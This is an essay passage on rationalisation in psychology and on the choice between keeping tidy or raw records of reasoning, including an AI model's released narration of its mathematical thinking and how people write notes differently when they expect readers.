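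Stafford, in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, disputes the evidence behind Cushman's account. If he is right, people may rationalize less often than Cushman supposes. Veit, Dewhurst and colleagues (2020), in *The rationale of rationalization*, broadly accept Cushman's idea of a useful fiction but think it is ambiguous, partly because he leaves it unclear whether beliefs and desires are real. If having a belief is mostly a matter of behaving in certain ways, the woman who recoiled in the snake example arguably already believed that snakes were dangerous, and her explanation was closer to the truth than Cushman allows.

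### A tidy record or a raw one

Anyone who keeps a record of reasoning has to decide how much to tidy it. A tidy version is easier to check and to teach from, but writers tend to leave out their wrong turns. Rough notes are closer to what happened, but they may be as useless to other people as Hadamard's were to him the next day.

When OpenAI announced that an early version of its Astra model had solved ten open problems in mathematics, it released manuscripts, Lean certificates and, for each solution, a model's "narration of its thinking process". Zvi's blog post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes a commenter who hoped the company was also keeping everything that had gone wrong, since this was probably more valuable to the future of mathematics. The commenter has a point, because mathematicians can't learn from a finished proof which promising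 approaches fail. They may not learn this from the narration either, because it is an account of the thinking rather than the thinking itself, and an account can leave things out.

How much of the raw record people need depends on what they want it for. Someone checking a theorem may not need it, but someone assessing the drug trial needs to know about the other nineteen drugs. In cases like the trial, it makes sense to publish a tidy account and keep the dated notes it was based on, so that a reader with doubts can compare the two.

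People write notes differently when they expect others to read them. A judge who knew that the parties would see any margin notes on the case papers would probably write fewer, and would be especially unlikely to record a personal dislike of someone in the case.
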